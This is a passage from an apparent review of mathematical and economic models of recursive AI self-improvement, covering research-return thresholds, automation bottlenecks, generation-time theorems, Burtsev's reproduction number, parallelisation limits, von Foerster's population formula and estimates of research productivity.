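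| Improvement in efficiency | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.5 (r = 1) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| About 1,000 times | 3.7 | 5 | 7.0 |
| About a million times | 5.6 | 10 | 20.9 |
| About a billion times | 6.5 | 15 | 48.8 |
| Infinite | 7.5 | never | never |

The threshold matters far more in the lower rows than near the top. Below the threshold, AI still becomes a thousand times more efficient in seven years, less than twice as long as the explosive case takes. If the possible improvement in algorithms ran out at a factor of a thousand, the speed of the first doubling would matter about as much as whether r was above or below 1. A small change in λ, from 0.4 to 0.6, also turns a process that slows down forever into one that reaches infinity, so historical estimates of r, which a later section covers, need to be precise to show which case applies.

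In this notation, Solomonoff's second equation has λ = 1 and β = 0. This makes r infinite, so his model explodes however little anyone spends.

Ord calls the efficiency model something of a lower bound, because machines could also do research that made them more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that helped more than improving efficiency. That is true if the rest of the model holds, but the model also assumes that machines can do every part of research and need only chips to think. Both assumptions make an explosion easier.

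### Tasks that resist automation

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the economics of recursive self-improvement rests partly on a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who worked out when automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. The obstacle is again the slow steps, in this case research tasks that only people can do.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models the rate of progress as an average of how much gets done on each task, with a parameter θ that sets the kind of average. At θ = 1, it is the ordinary average, so high output on one task makes up for low output on another. At θ = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the slowest tasks, as when a program has to finish one step before it starts the next. Jones's earlier study with Ahmadpoor, covering hundreds of scientific and technological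 fields, found a median θ of about −1.

If a third of research spending goes on machines and they become infinitely productive at their current tasks, progress speeds up by a factor of only 2.25 when θ = −1. This is the product of two factors of 1.5. One comes from removing a third of the total delay, and the other from moving the machines' budget to the remaining tasks, which people do. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need microscopes or particle accelerators, even infinite intelligence speeds up progress by just 44 per cent.

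It helps far more to take over tasks that people do now. In the same example, with infinitely productive machines, the limits are:

| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| 99% | 22,500 times |

Jones defines AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times faster. To meet that standard, machines need to take over slightly more than half of the tasks humans do, however intelligent the machines are. If they took over 60 per cent, they would have to become about 100 times more productive than machines are now. At 80 per cent, they would have to become only about ten times more productive.

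This threshold is for a speed-up, not a singularity. Jones's model takes improvements in the machines as given, so it has no loop in which research improves them. It shows how large a burst of progress a given level of automation could produce. Jones expects such bursts to fade where progress is normally exponential, since the evidence on economic growth and Moore's law suggests that ideas get harder to find. Applied to the loop, the model implies that if people keep a fixed share of the tasks and the number of people doesn't grow, research effort has a ceiling, and AI labour can no longer rise in step with efficiency. Acceleration must then stop, even if r was above 1 at the start.

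How far to trust these numbers depends on θ. The value of −1 comes from a study of differences in the people who do research, not in the machines. Jones also points out that computers now do in a minute a regression that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is persuasive about economics, but AI research may have weaker bottlenecks. Jones says that superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in fields such as software design, where nearly all the tasks are mental. However, AI research also requires training runs and experiments, which are not mental tasks. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well research labour can substitute for experimental computing was inconclusive.

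### Several technologies at once

The simple condition also assumes that AI software improves in isolation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of technologies in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. It adds an economic feedback loop, in which higher output funds more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive when these loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

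Software and hardware can sustain an acceleration together even when neither could alone. Suppose software improves at a rate proportional to S^0.9 × H^0.2, where S is the level of software and H the level of hardware, and hardware improves at a rate proportional to H^0.9 × S^0.2. If software doubles while hardware stands still, software's percentage growth rate falls by about 7 per cent, and the same holds for hardware if it doubles while software stands still. If both double, each improves 2^1.1 times as fast, which is more than double, so both percentage growth rates rise by about 7 per cent. In general, growth is explosive whenever the dominant eigenvalue of the table of exponents exceeds 1. Here it is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1.

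In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5 per cent of research elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. The date is less useful than the finding that a small amount of automation in other sectors can have a large effect, because it connects feedback loops that could not sustain acceleration alone.

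They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. This is compatible with Jones, who models a different question. In Jones's example, halving the share of tasks left to people quadruples the greatest possible speed-up. Acceleration may continue if the bottleneck keeps shrinking, but it ends if the bottleneck stays fixed. The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether machines take over the last research tasks at a steady pace or those tasks turn out to be the hardest to automate.

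### An estimate of the loop's present strength

Cunningham and colleagues write the condition in a way that doesn't require anyone to know the exact shape of the equations. They use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Better algorithms affect the search for further algorithms directly, mostly by leaving harder problems behind. They also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems do better research. Acceleration sustains itself if

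direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

In the simple model, the direct effect is 1 − β and the product in brackets is λ, so this is the same condition as before. Writing it this way lets researchers try to measure each part.

A rough estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, to measure capability. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. The return to research is taken to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must then roughly double research effort, or increase it by about 15 per cent per point.

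They compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that the company's Claude models made them four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 when the benefit was close to zero, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the engineers were right, their productivity rose by only about 9 per cent per point. Meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. In terms of the multiplication factor, each doubling of efficiency would lead to a little over half of another doubling. A loop of that strength more than doubles the progress that comes from hiring people and buying chips, but it can't keep accelerating without them.

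The calculation suggests that the loop is below the threshold, but the margin is too small, given the uncertainty, to rule out that it is above. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent a point, and the loop would already be above it. On the other hand, the engineers probably overestimated their gains, and research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. An average over more than a year also hides any recent change, and the effect of each further point on research is probably increasing.

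Crossing the threshold might speed up progress only briefly. Suppose that training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. The total compute needed can then fall by at most half, however efficient that process becomes. Acceleration could also be narrow, with AI systems rapidly getting better at writing efficient code, where results are easy to check, without improving as much in the wider abilities that matter to the economy.

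The assumption that compute stays fixed raises another complication, because research by Hans Gundlach and others suggests that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula min(A, T) × T for capability, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T is fixed at 100, better algorithms help until A reaches 100, and capability then stays at 10,000. They add that this pattern may partly reflect what people chose to work on, since there was little reason to look for algorithms suited to a fixed supply of compute while compute was growing quickly.

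Better AI earns money that buys more chips and data, so this economic loop could supply more compute. Including it makes the condition for acceleration easier to meet, though Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loop to work more slowly than the algorithmic one.

### A reproduction number for AI research

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number very similar to Yudkowsky's k. It is the amount by which a better AI could raise research productivity, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and training to reach the next system, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 30 per cent while making further progress 10 per cent harder. If half of the gain survives, the number is 1.5, and small improvements grow from one cycle to the next. If only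 a quarter survives, the number is 0.75, and small improvements die away even though the AI is equally capable.

The onset threshold is therefore a property of the whole research process, not a particular level of machine intelligence. Fast progress is poor evidence of having crossed it, because in Burtsev's basic model more money and staff speed up research without changing the reproduction number. A laboratory could advance very quickly while below the threshold, or cross it without any visible jump, especially if each cycle takes a long time.

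The reproduction number can fall again. In the version of the model with a limit on what the current kind of AI can achieve, research gets harder in inverse proportion to the distance left to that limit. If the strength of the feedback stays the same, a reproduction number that starts at 2 falls to 1 halfway to the limit, and percentage gains start to shrink from there. A new kind of AI could move the limit and start the process again.

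Burtsev also applies the mathematics of connected technologies to connected laboratories. If ideas, staff and tools move freely enough between laboratories, the whole field could be above the threshold even if every laboratory is below it by itself. This weakens the argument that Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson, because total progress could be fast even if Hanson is right that no single project will contribute more than a small part of it. If the field crosses the threshold only as a whole, a runaway by one project is less likely, and nobody could detect the threshold by studying one company.

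### Limits on power and bandwidth

All these conditions describe growth while resources allow it. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask when physical limits rule out a singularity. If capability I grows at a rate of at least a × I^p, where a is a positive constant and p is above 1, it reaches infinity in finite time. But electricity, cooling, memory and the speed of data links all limit how much computing a data centre can do per second. If those limits also cap the rate of improvement, capability cannot reach infinity in finite time.

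Suppose that capability I starts at 1 and grows at the rate 0.1 × I² a year, which would take it to infinity in ten years. If the power supply limits the gain to 10 units a year, growth becomes linear after nine years. This prevents a singularity, but capability has risen tenfold by then and doubles in the tenth year. A proof that capability stays finite therefore doesn't by itself rule out a large and rapid increase, and people can raise a power cap by building more power stations.

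Jafari and colleagues propose that operators estimate p from their own records and cut power or throughput if p gets too high. As with chess ratings, the result depends on the scale used for the score. A score that rises in a straight line has a p of 0, but the exponential of that same score has a p of 1. The limits on power are easier to measure. They apply to a flow, so a data centre can hit one without being near an exhaustion point.

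## Models that count the time each improvement cycle takes

The growth models described so far mostly treat improvement as continuous, so every gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new AI model before it can help build the next one. Ord argues that modellers have neglected the time this takes, called the generation time, although it determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

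### Growth that outruns every exponential but stays finite

Suppose the growth of capability A depends only on its current level, so that dA/dt = f(A) for some formula f that is always positive. Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

If the total is finite, A reaches infinity on that date; otherwise it never does. Ord calls a finite total the blow-up condition.

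If dA/dt = A², for example, going from A to 2A takes time 1/(2A), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting from A = 1, the doublings take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

The result is different for dA/dt = A × ln A. The percentage growth rate is ln A, which eventually exceeds any fixed rate, so A overtakes every exponential, but it never reaches infinity. The logarithm of A grows at a rate equal to itself, so it doubles every 0.69 units of time, and each doubling squares A. A process that starts at 10 therefore reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, at intervals of 0.69 units, and is still finite after any number of squarings. With another factor of ln A, dA/dt = A × (ln A)², each squaring takes half as long as the one before, and a process that starts at 10 reaches infinity after 0.43 units.

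The power-law model leaves out this middle kind of growth, because its curves go straight from exponential to singular as the exponent passes 1. Ord suggests that A × ln A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. This growth is still a narrow case in continuous models, since a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth out of it.

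### When improvement comes in steps

When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, each round of feedback takes about a tenth of a second because the sound has to cross the gap. AI development also proceeds in steps, but each can take months or years.

If the same formula, A², gives the gain but the gain arrives only at the end of each cycle, each new value is A + A². Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each cycle takes one unit of time, capability has reached 2 when the continuous version reaches infinity. The version with cycles never reaches infinity, because only finitely many cycles fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. That is true of any formula for the gains, as long as the cycles can't get shorter than some minimum.

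Singular growth becomes possible again if the cycles keep getting shorter. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the cycles, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ and so on, add up to a finite total.
- Capability eventually passes every level as the number of cycles increases.

If the cycle lengths have a finite total and capability has no ceiling, infinitely many cycles fit before a finite date and take capability past every level. If the lengths have no finite total, only finitely many cycles fit before any date. If capability has a ceiling, more cycles can't raise it past that ceiling. Both conditions must therefore hold, and meeting one by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other.

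Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In one, cycle number n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of A, where A is the current capability. From a start of 1, capability rises to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth cycle it is a number with 620 digits. There is still no singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, grows without limit. The third and fourth terms add up to more than a half, as do the next four, the next eight and so on, so capability remains finite at any given time.

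Now suppose that cycle n takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to capability. The times add up to about 100.6 units, but the gains have no finite total, so capability reaches infinity within that time.

The pair shows how sharply the result depends on cycle times, but the singular process stays far behind the other until the very end. At time 100, just over half a unit before it reaches infinity, it has gained only about 516, whereas the other process passed 600 digits shortly after time 2. The singular process catches up only when its cycles last less than 10^−200 of a unit, which has no physical meaning. Whether a curve has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how much capability grows in any period that people could live through.

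Doubling time can't replace generation time in the theorem. In the stepped version of A², the fifth cycle multiplies capability by 1,807, which is nearly eleven doublings in one unit of time. The doubling time falls towards zero, but there is still no singularity because the cycle length is fixed.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) obtain a similar result in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, using a continuous model with a delay. An improvement makes further progress harder as soon as someone finds it, but it adds to research labour only after a fixed deployment time. In this model any delay, however short, removes the singularity, though growth is still extremely fast. With a delay of three months and returns to research of r = 1.386, a value they use only for illustration, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles every 6.4 months. At that pace, capability would rise from a million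 times a reference level to a trillion times that level in about half a year.

### Phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops, such as developing a successor to the current machines for printing chips, take decades. Designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of AI development, and redesigning it repeatedly would probably soon stop helping if the model stayed the same.

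If the cycles shorten to a minimum and each one multiplies capability by the same factor, an explosion would go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and growth is exponential.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the cycles get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The cycles reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

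Suppose that every cycle doubles capability, that the first takes a year, and that each later one is 10 per cent shorter until cycles reach a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, capability would reach a singularity after ten years. With it, the cycles stop shortening after about 9.2 years, when capability has risen nearly 17-million-fold. From then on capability doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year. A model that left out the minimum would therefore be correct for more than nine years and wrong only in the last ten months before its predicted singularity.

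So the theorem is not very reassuring. As Ord points out, if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord does think that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, according to the summary of an interview that the podcast host Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026. The theorem alone doesn't fully support this view, since a process can be explosive in practice without approaching infinity.

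### Why more researchers may not shorten the cycle

If AI systems do the research, a laboratory could run millions of copies. In the standard growth model, enough copies could make each cycle arbitrarily short. With λ = 0.6, having a trillion times as many researchers makes research about 16 million times as fast, so a year of research would take about two seconds.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. Engineers can't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there are, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, could let them do more of this work at the same time. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". At any moment,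 useful research effort is limited by the number of researchers or the number the available tools can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller.

AI research has two bottlenecks of this kind. The first is that experiments have serial depth, meaning some computations have to wait for the results of others. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments in parallel, but finishing each experiment sooner takes other advances, such as faster chips. The second is that researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Laboratories can't avoid these bottlenecks by running every possible experiment at once, because even a model with ten trillion parameters that are each just a 0 or a 1 has 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings, far too many to store or test.

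The effect on a take-off depends on how fast the tools improve. In the earlier case with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers. To keep the percentage growth rate constant, useful research effort has to rise 1.78 times with each doubling of efficiency. If the tools can make use of twice as many researchers each time, the usual result holds and growth explodes. If they can handle only 1.9 times as many, growth still explodes, but more slowly. At 1.78 times, growth is exponential, and below that it slows down. The first three outcomes correspond to Trammell's cases, while the last goes further than any of them.

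This weakens one common inference from historical data. If the quality of algorithms has grown more slowly than the research effort behind it, neither kind of model predicts an explosion with fixed inputs. If quality has grown faster than effort, the standard model predicts an explosion, but Trammell's model also requires an estimate of how fast the tools for parallel work improve, which hardly anyone has studied.

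Artificial researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to greatly increase how many can work together, but a one-time increase does not keep raising the limit. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics may have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. Training could make the copies more varied, and individual systems could also become better researchers, which would speed up progress without increasing their number.

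Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. Researchers could measure the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They could then see when extra agents start to duplicate work, and how much improved coordination tools help.

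### A reproduction number with a delay

Burtsev puts the strength of the feedback and its delay into one model. In symbols, the reproduction number described earlier is

R = χa/σ

Here a is the recursive gain, the amount by which better AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of it that reaches the next system, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. Both a and σ are proportional changes per unit of capability. (The paper's conclusion misprints the formula as χ/aσ, which would mean that stronger feedback lowers R.)

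To see why 1 is the onset threshold, suppose that capability is rising at speed v when a lucky discovery puts it ahead by a small amount ξ. Because the remaining problems are harder, progress slows by v × σ × ξ. Once the discovery has gone through the development cycle, feedback speeds progress up by v × χa × ξ. The lead grows if χa is larger than σ and shrinks if it is smaller.

Since v appears in both terms, it doesn't affect which is larger, so the speed of progress is poor evidence of whether R is above 1.

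Because each improvement cycle takes time τ, a lead can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however fast research proceeds. Its growth rate therefore can't exceed (ln R)/τ. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes half a year, the lead needs at least ten months to double. If research moves so slowly that problems get only 10 per cent harder each year, the same R gives a doubling time of about 15 years, and hardly anyone would notice that the loop had crossed the threshold. Similarly, the chain reaction in Fermi's pile grew slowly because it depended on delayed neutrons.

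R can rise above 1 and then fall again. Burtsev uses a scale on which x = 0 is present capability and x = 1 is the limit of the current approach to AI. In the main scenarios σ is β/(1 − x), so research gets harder without limit as x approaches 1, and χ is 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), so more of the gain gets through as AI improves. This gives

R = a × χ × (1 − x)/β

With a = 3, β = 2 and k = 10, the value at x = 0.2 is easy to check by hand. Since e^(−2) is about 0.135, χ is 1/1.135, or 0.88. R is then 3 × 0.88 × 0.8/2, or about 1.06. The same calculation at other points gives:

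| Capability x | Fraction of gain that gets through (χ) | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The loop is above the threshold only between about x = 0.11 and x = 0.30. R first rises because more of the gain gets through, then falls because the remaining problems get harder faster than the feedback can compensate.

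### From 72 years to less than half a year

Burtsev puts artificial general intelligence (AGI) at x = 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at x = 0.8. AGI here means broad competence across a set of important tasks, and ASI means much better performance on the same tasks. The scenarios differ only in the recursive gain a.

| Recursive gain a | Years until AGI | Years until ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
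|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Feedback affects the arrival of ASI much more than that of AGI, because its effects have longer to accumulate. Even at a = 0.5, where R never gets near 1, feedback brings ASI forward by about 22 years. At a = 3, R rises only slightly above 1 and falls below it again before AGI, yet the interval between AGI and ASI shrinks from 72 years to about 12. The size of a is therefore a better guide to the pace of change than whether R has passed 1.

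These numbers are not forecasts, because the table shows that the result depends strongly on a, and no direct measurements constrain a, β or k. Burtsev assumed a half-year cycle and, based loosely on expert surveys, chose a rate of progress that puts AGI in 2050 without feedback. The 72 years between AGI and ASI without feedback also depend on where the milestones are set. Capability then reaches x after 24 × x/(1 − x) years, which gives 24 years for AGI at 0.5 and 96 for ASI at 0.8. Putting ASI at 0.7 instead would cut the interval to 32 years, even without feedback.

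### Laboratories that cross the threshold together

Suppose that each improvement at one laboratory leads to 0.8 further improvements there. It also leads to 0.3 at a second laboratory, through publications, shared software or staff who change jobs. Improvements at the second laboratory have the same effects there and at the first. If the first laboratory makes 100 improvements, the next round brings 80 there and 30 at the second, or 110 in total. The round after that brings 73 and 48, or 121. Each laboratory's own reproduction number is 0.8, so its improvements would die away if it worked alone, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1.

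Burtsev compares three imaginary networks of this kind. In a group of secretive laboratories, the leader's R is exactly 1 and the others' are lower. They reach AGI after 10.4 years and ASI 6.1 years later. In an open network, every laboratory's R is below 1, but improvements spread easily. It reaches AGI after 9.8 years and ASI 2.8 years later, despite putting in 20 per cent less effort. Competing international blocs put in 20 per cent more effort than the secretive laboratories, but share less than the open network and have longer delays. They reach AGI first, after 9.0 years, and ASI 4.5 years later.

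In these examples, extra effort helps most with reaching AGI early, and sharing helps most with the step from AGI to ASI. The networks differ in several ways at once, including cycle length, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributes. Burtsev also assumed the amount of sharing instead of measuring it.

### What measurements can show

Ord warns that we can't tell from returns over a finite period whether growth will explode, unless we already know the shape of the curve. The blow-up condition depends on f(A) all the way to infinity, so any observed range is compatible with either outcome. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. That is faster than exponential, but if the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, capability follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and stays finite at every date.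 It could still reach a singularity if the rate later rose more steeply, and so could a process whose returns look poor today.

Ord would still count high returns as some evidence for an explosion and low returns as some evidence against one. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that the loop is below the threshold is therefore limited evidence against an explosion, because it covers only a little over a year of progress. Ord also suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times. This is sensible because generation times are much easier to measure than intelligence.

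Knowing the shape of the curve makes the problem easier, but not trivial. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the original rate of progress, and only has to decide whether that rate is constant or accelerating in one particular way. If each improvement doubles capability, and r is again 1.386, their formula gives about eight improvements before the chance of error falls to 5 per cent. By then, only a little over a tenth of the expected time to the singularity is left. If each improvement adds 5 per cent to capability, the observer needs about 45 of them, but more than 40 per cent of the time is left.

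Small steps make acceleration easier to detect because they provide more data for the same rise in capability. A regulator who watched improvements inside a laboratory could therefore notice acceleration earlier than one who waited for major new models. Real observers would need more data than an ideal observer because they don't know the original rate exactly and can't see every improvement.

The choice of scale is another problem, because AI progress, such as improvement in chess programs, can be exponential on one scale and linear on another. Ord points out that a singularity is still a singularity on a logarithmic scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. Growth that is faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time may not stay faster than exponential on that scale. For example, the logarithm of e^(t²) is t², which grows more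 slowly than an exponential.

Other changes of scale can create a singularity where nothing remarkable happens. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system completes 90 per cent of its tasks correctly and this figure rises by two percentage points a year. The average number of tasks per failure is 10 at the start, then 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, and in the fifth year it becomes infinite. These numbers form a hyperbola, but accuracy has only risen in a straight line to 100 per cent. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a physics term for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure.

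Ord thinks that METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. It measures how long a task AI systems can complete reliably, based on the time a skilled person needs for it. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, however long they were. It might still be bad at learning from new experience or coming up with original ideas, and another system might solve harder problems with less computing power. Even unlimited efficiency might not help much with work whose quality nobody can score automatically. The horizon also doesn't measure how long AI developers take to build each new system, so a rapid rise in it is weak evidence that generation times are falling.

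## Historical statistics on growth and research

Long before anyone could measure AI progress, researchers fitted a singular growth curve to real data, on the number of people alive. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, covering the time from Christ to 1958. They fitted this formula, in which N is the number of people and t is the year:

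N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator shrinks to zero as t approaches 2026.87, so N goes to infinity. They gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Because the exponent is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time that remains before that date.

They also had a reason to expect this shape. In most species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive, and its percentage growth rate would rise with its size. The formula fitted the past well, with a typical error of about 7 per cent. The table compares it with the actual mid-year population, in billions.

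| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

The date has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive.

For more than thirty years the population stayed slightly above the formula's prediction. Stuart Umpleby pointed this out in *Science* in 1987, and according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, it was still true in 1994. The web article *End of the world in 2026?* dates the population's break from the formula to around 2000. But the growth rate had fallen too low about twenty years earlier. In 1980 the formula required growth of 2.1 per cent a year, while the actual rate was about 1.8 per cent and falling. A total responds slowly to a change in its growth rate, so anyone who compared only the totals would have kept trusting the formula.

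Growth slowed mainly because birth rates fell, as the fact-checking organisation Faktoje (2024) notes. *End of the world in 2026?* suggests that the formula failed because it ignored finite resources. Birth rates are the better explanation, since they fell while the food supply per person was growing and resources were far from exhausted. Von Foerster's team had calculated that birth rates would have to fall by about half, to slightly more than two children per family, to prevent runaway growth.

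For AI, this history is mostly relevant to assumption 8, that someone runs the loop and nobody stops it. The population loop broke because parents chose to have fewer children. The number of AIs doing research depends on how much computing power companies choose to buy, and companies may have no similar reason to stop.

The formula also fails when run backwards, because it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

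### Population and technology

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained accelerating population growth with a feedback loop between people and technology. According to Ord, Kremer found that over the last million years population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size. Kremer's equations gave hyperbolic growth in both population and productivity.

In a simple version of the loop, more people have more ideas, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population. Better technology feeds more people, so the population rises in step with technology. The population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to the population itself, which gives von Foerster's curve with an exponent of exactly 1.

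The usual objection is that the data are unreliable. Nobody counted the world's population until modern times, and the figures for prehistory are guesses based on archaeological finds and on how densely hunter-gatherers are likely to have lived. If the people who made those guesses assumed smooth growth to fill the gaps, they put part of the pattern into the data. A hyperbola can also fit a series that consists of a few separate jumps, such as the arrival of farming and of industry. The statistics for recent centuries are much better, but they cover only a small part of the period.

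If Kremer's pattern is real, it supports something like assumption 3, that each improvement adds more to the power of research than to the difficulty of the next improvement. For a very long time, the extra ideas from a growing population would have outweighed any tendency for ideas to get harder to find. The loop broke because richer societies stopped turning better technology into more children, not because ideas became too hard to find.

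An AI company can turn better technology directly into more researchers by running more copies of its models on the same chips. This makes the loop easier to sustain. It also makes it much faster, because raising a person takes about two decades. But the ideas in Kremer's data include the plough and the steam engine, and how quickly those got harder to find is weak evidence of how quickly ideas for training AI models will get harder to find.

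### What falling research productivity means

Better data exist for modern research. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the best-known study of the question. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it, and estimated that number by dividing research spending by researchers' pay.

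*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives figures for the whole US economy. Between 1948 and 2014, total factor productivity (the part of output that labour and capital do not account for) grew by 1.41 per cent a year, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year. The number of researchers multiplied but growth did not speed up, so each researcher contributed less and less to it.

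The most famous case in the study is Moore's law, where the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which is the figure Thorstad uses. Research productivity fell similarly in other fields. Thorstad cites a study which found that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

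These declines would rule out an intelligence explosion only if the difficulty of research grew faster than the supply of researchers.

Suppose 100 AI researchers double their own efficiency in a year, and the next doubling would take 120 researchers a year. Productivity per researcher has fallen by a sixth. But the same chips can now run 200 researchers, so the second doubling takes less than a year. After ten such doublings, each researcher is about a sixth as productive as at the start, but there are about a thousand times as many. If each doubling instead needed three times as much research as the last, the second would take 300 researchers a year, and progress would slow down because the chips could run only 200.

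Growth can therefore accelerate as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before, that is, as long as r, the returns to research, is above 1.

Moore's law is well on the explosive side of this boundary. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled a little over four times. That makes r about 5, and each doubling needed about 14 per cent more research than the one before. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also reports about five doublings of computing per dollar for each doubling of research effort. This is one of the highest values of r measured, although critics cite Moore's law more often than any other case as evidence of diminishing returns.

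There are two reasons not to apply this figure directly to AI. First, the research effort behind Moore's law included equipment as well as thinking, and AI systems would directly supply only the thinking. Forethought notes that counting only the thinking would lower r, as would approaching physical limits. Second, factories have to make the better chips before any AI researchers can run on them.

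The US economy is on the other side of the boundary. Bloom and colleagues' central estimate of its r is about 0.32, so each doubling of productivity needs almost nine times as much research as the last. Erdil and colleagues get about 0.25 with a different statistical method.

However, Erdil and colleagues have serious doubts about the data. Research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 66 years of figures contain about as much information on λ and β, the two parts of r, as three independent observations would. By the usual statistical standard, they could not even rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. The estimate of r is reliable only if one already believes, reasonably but on other grounds, that this research caused the growth.

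### Estimates for software

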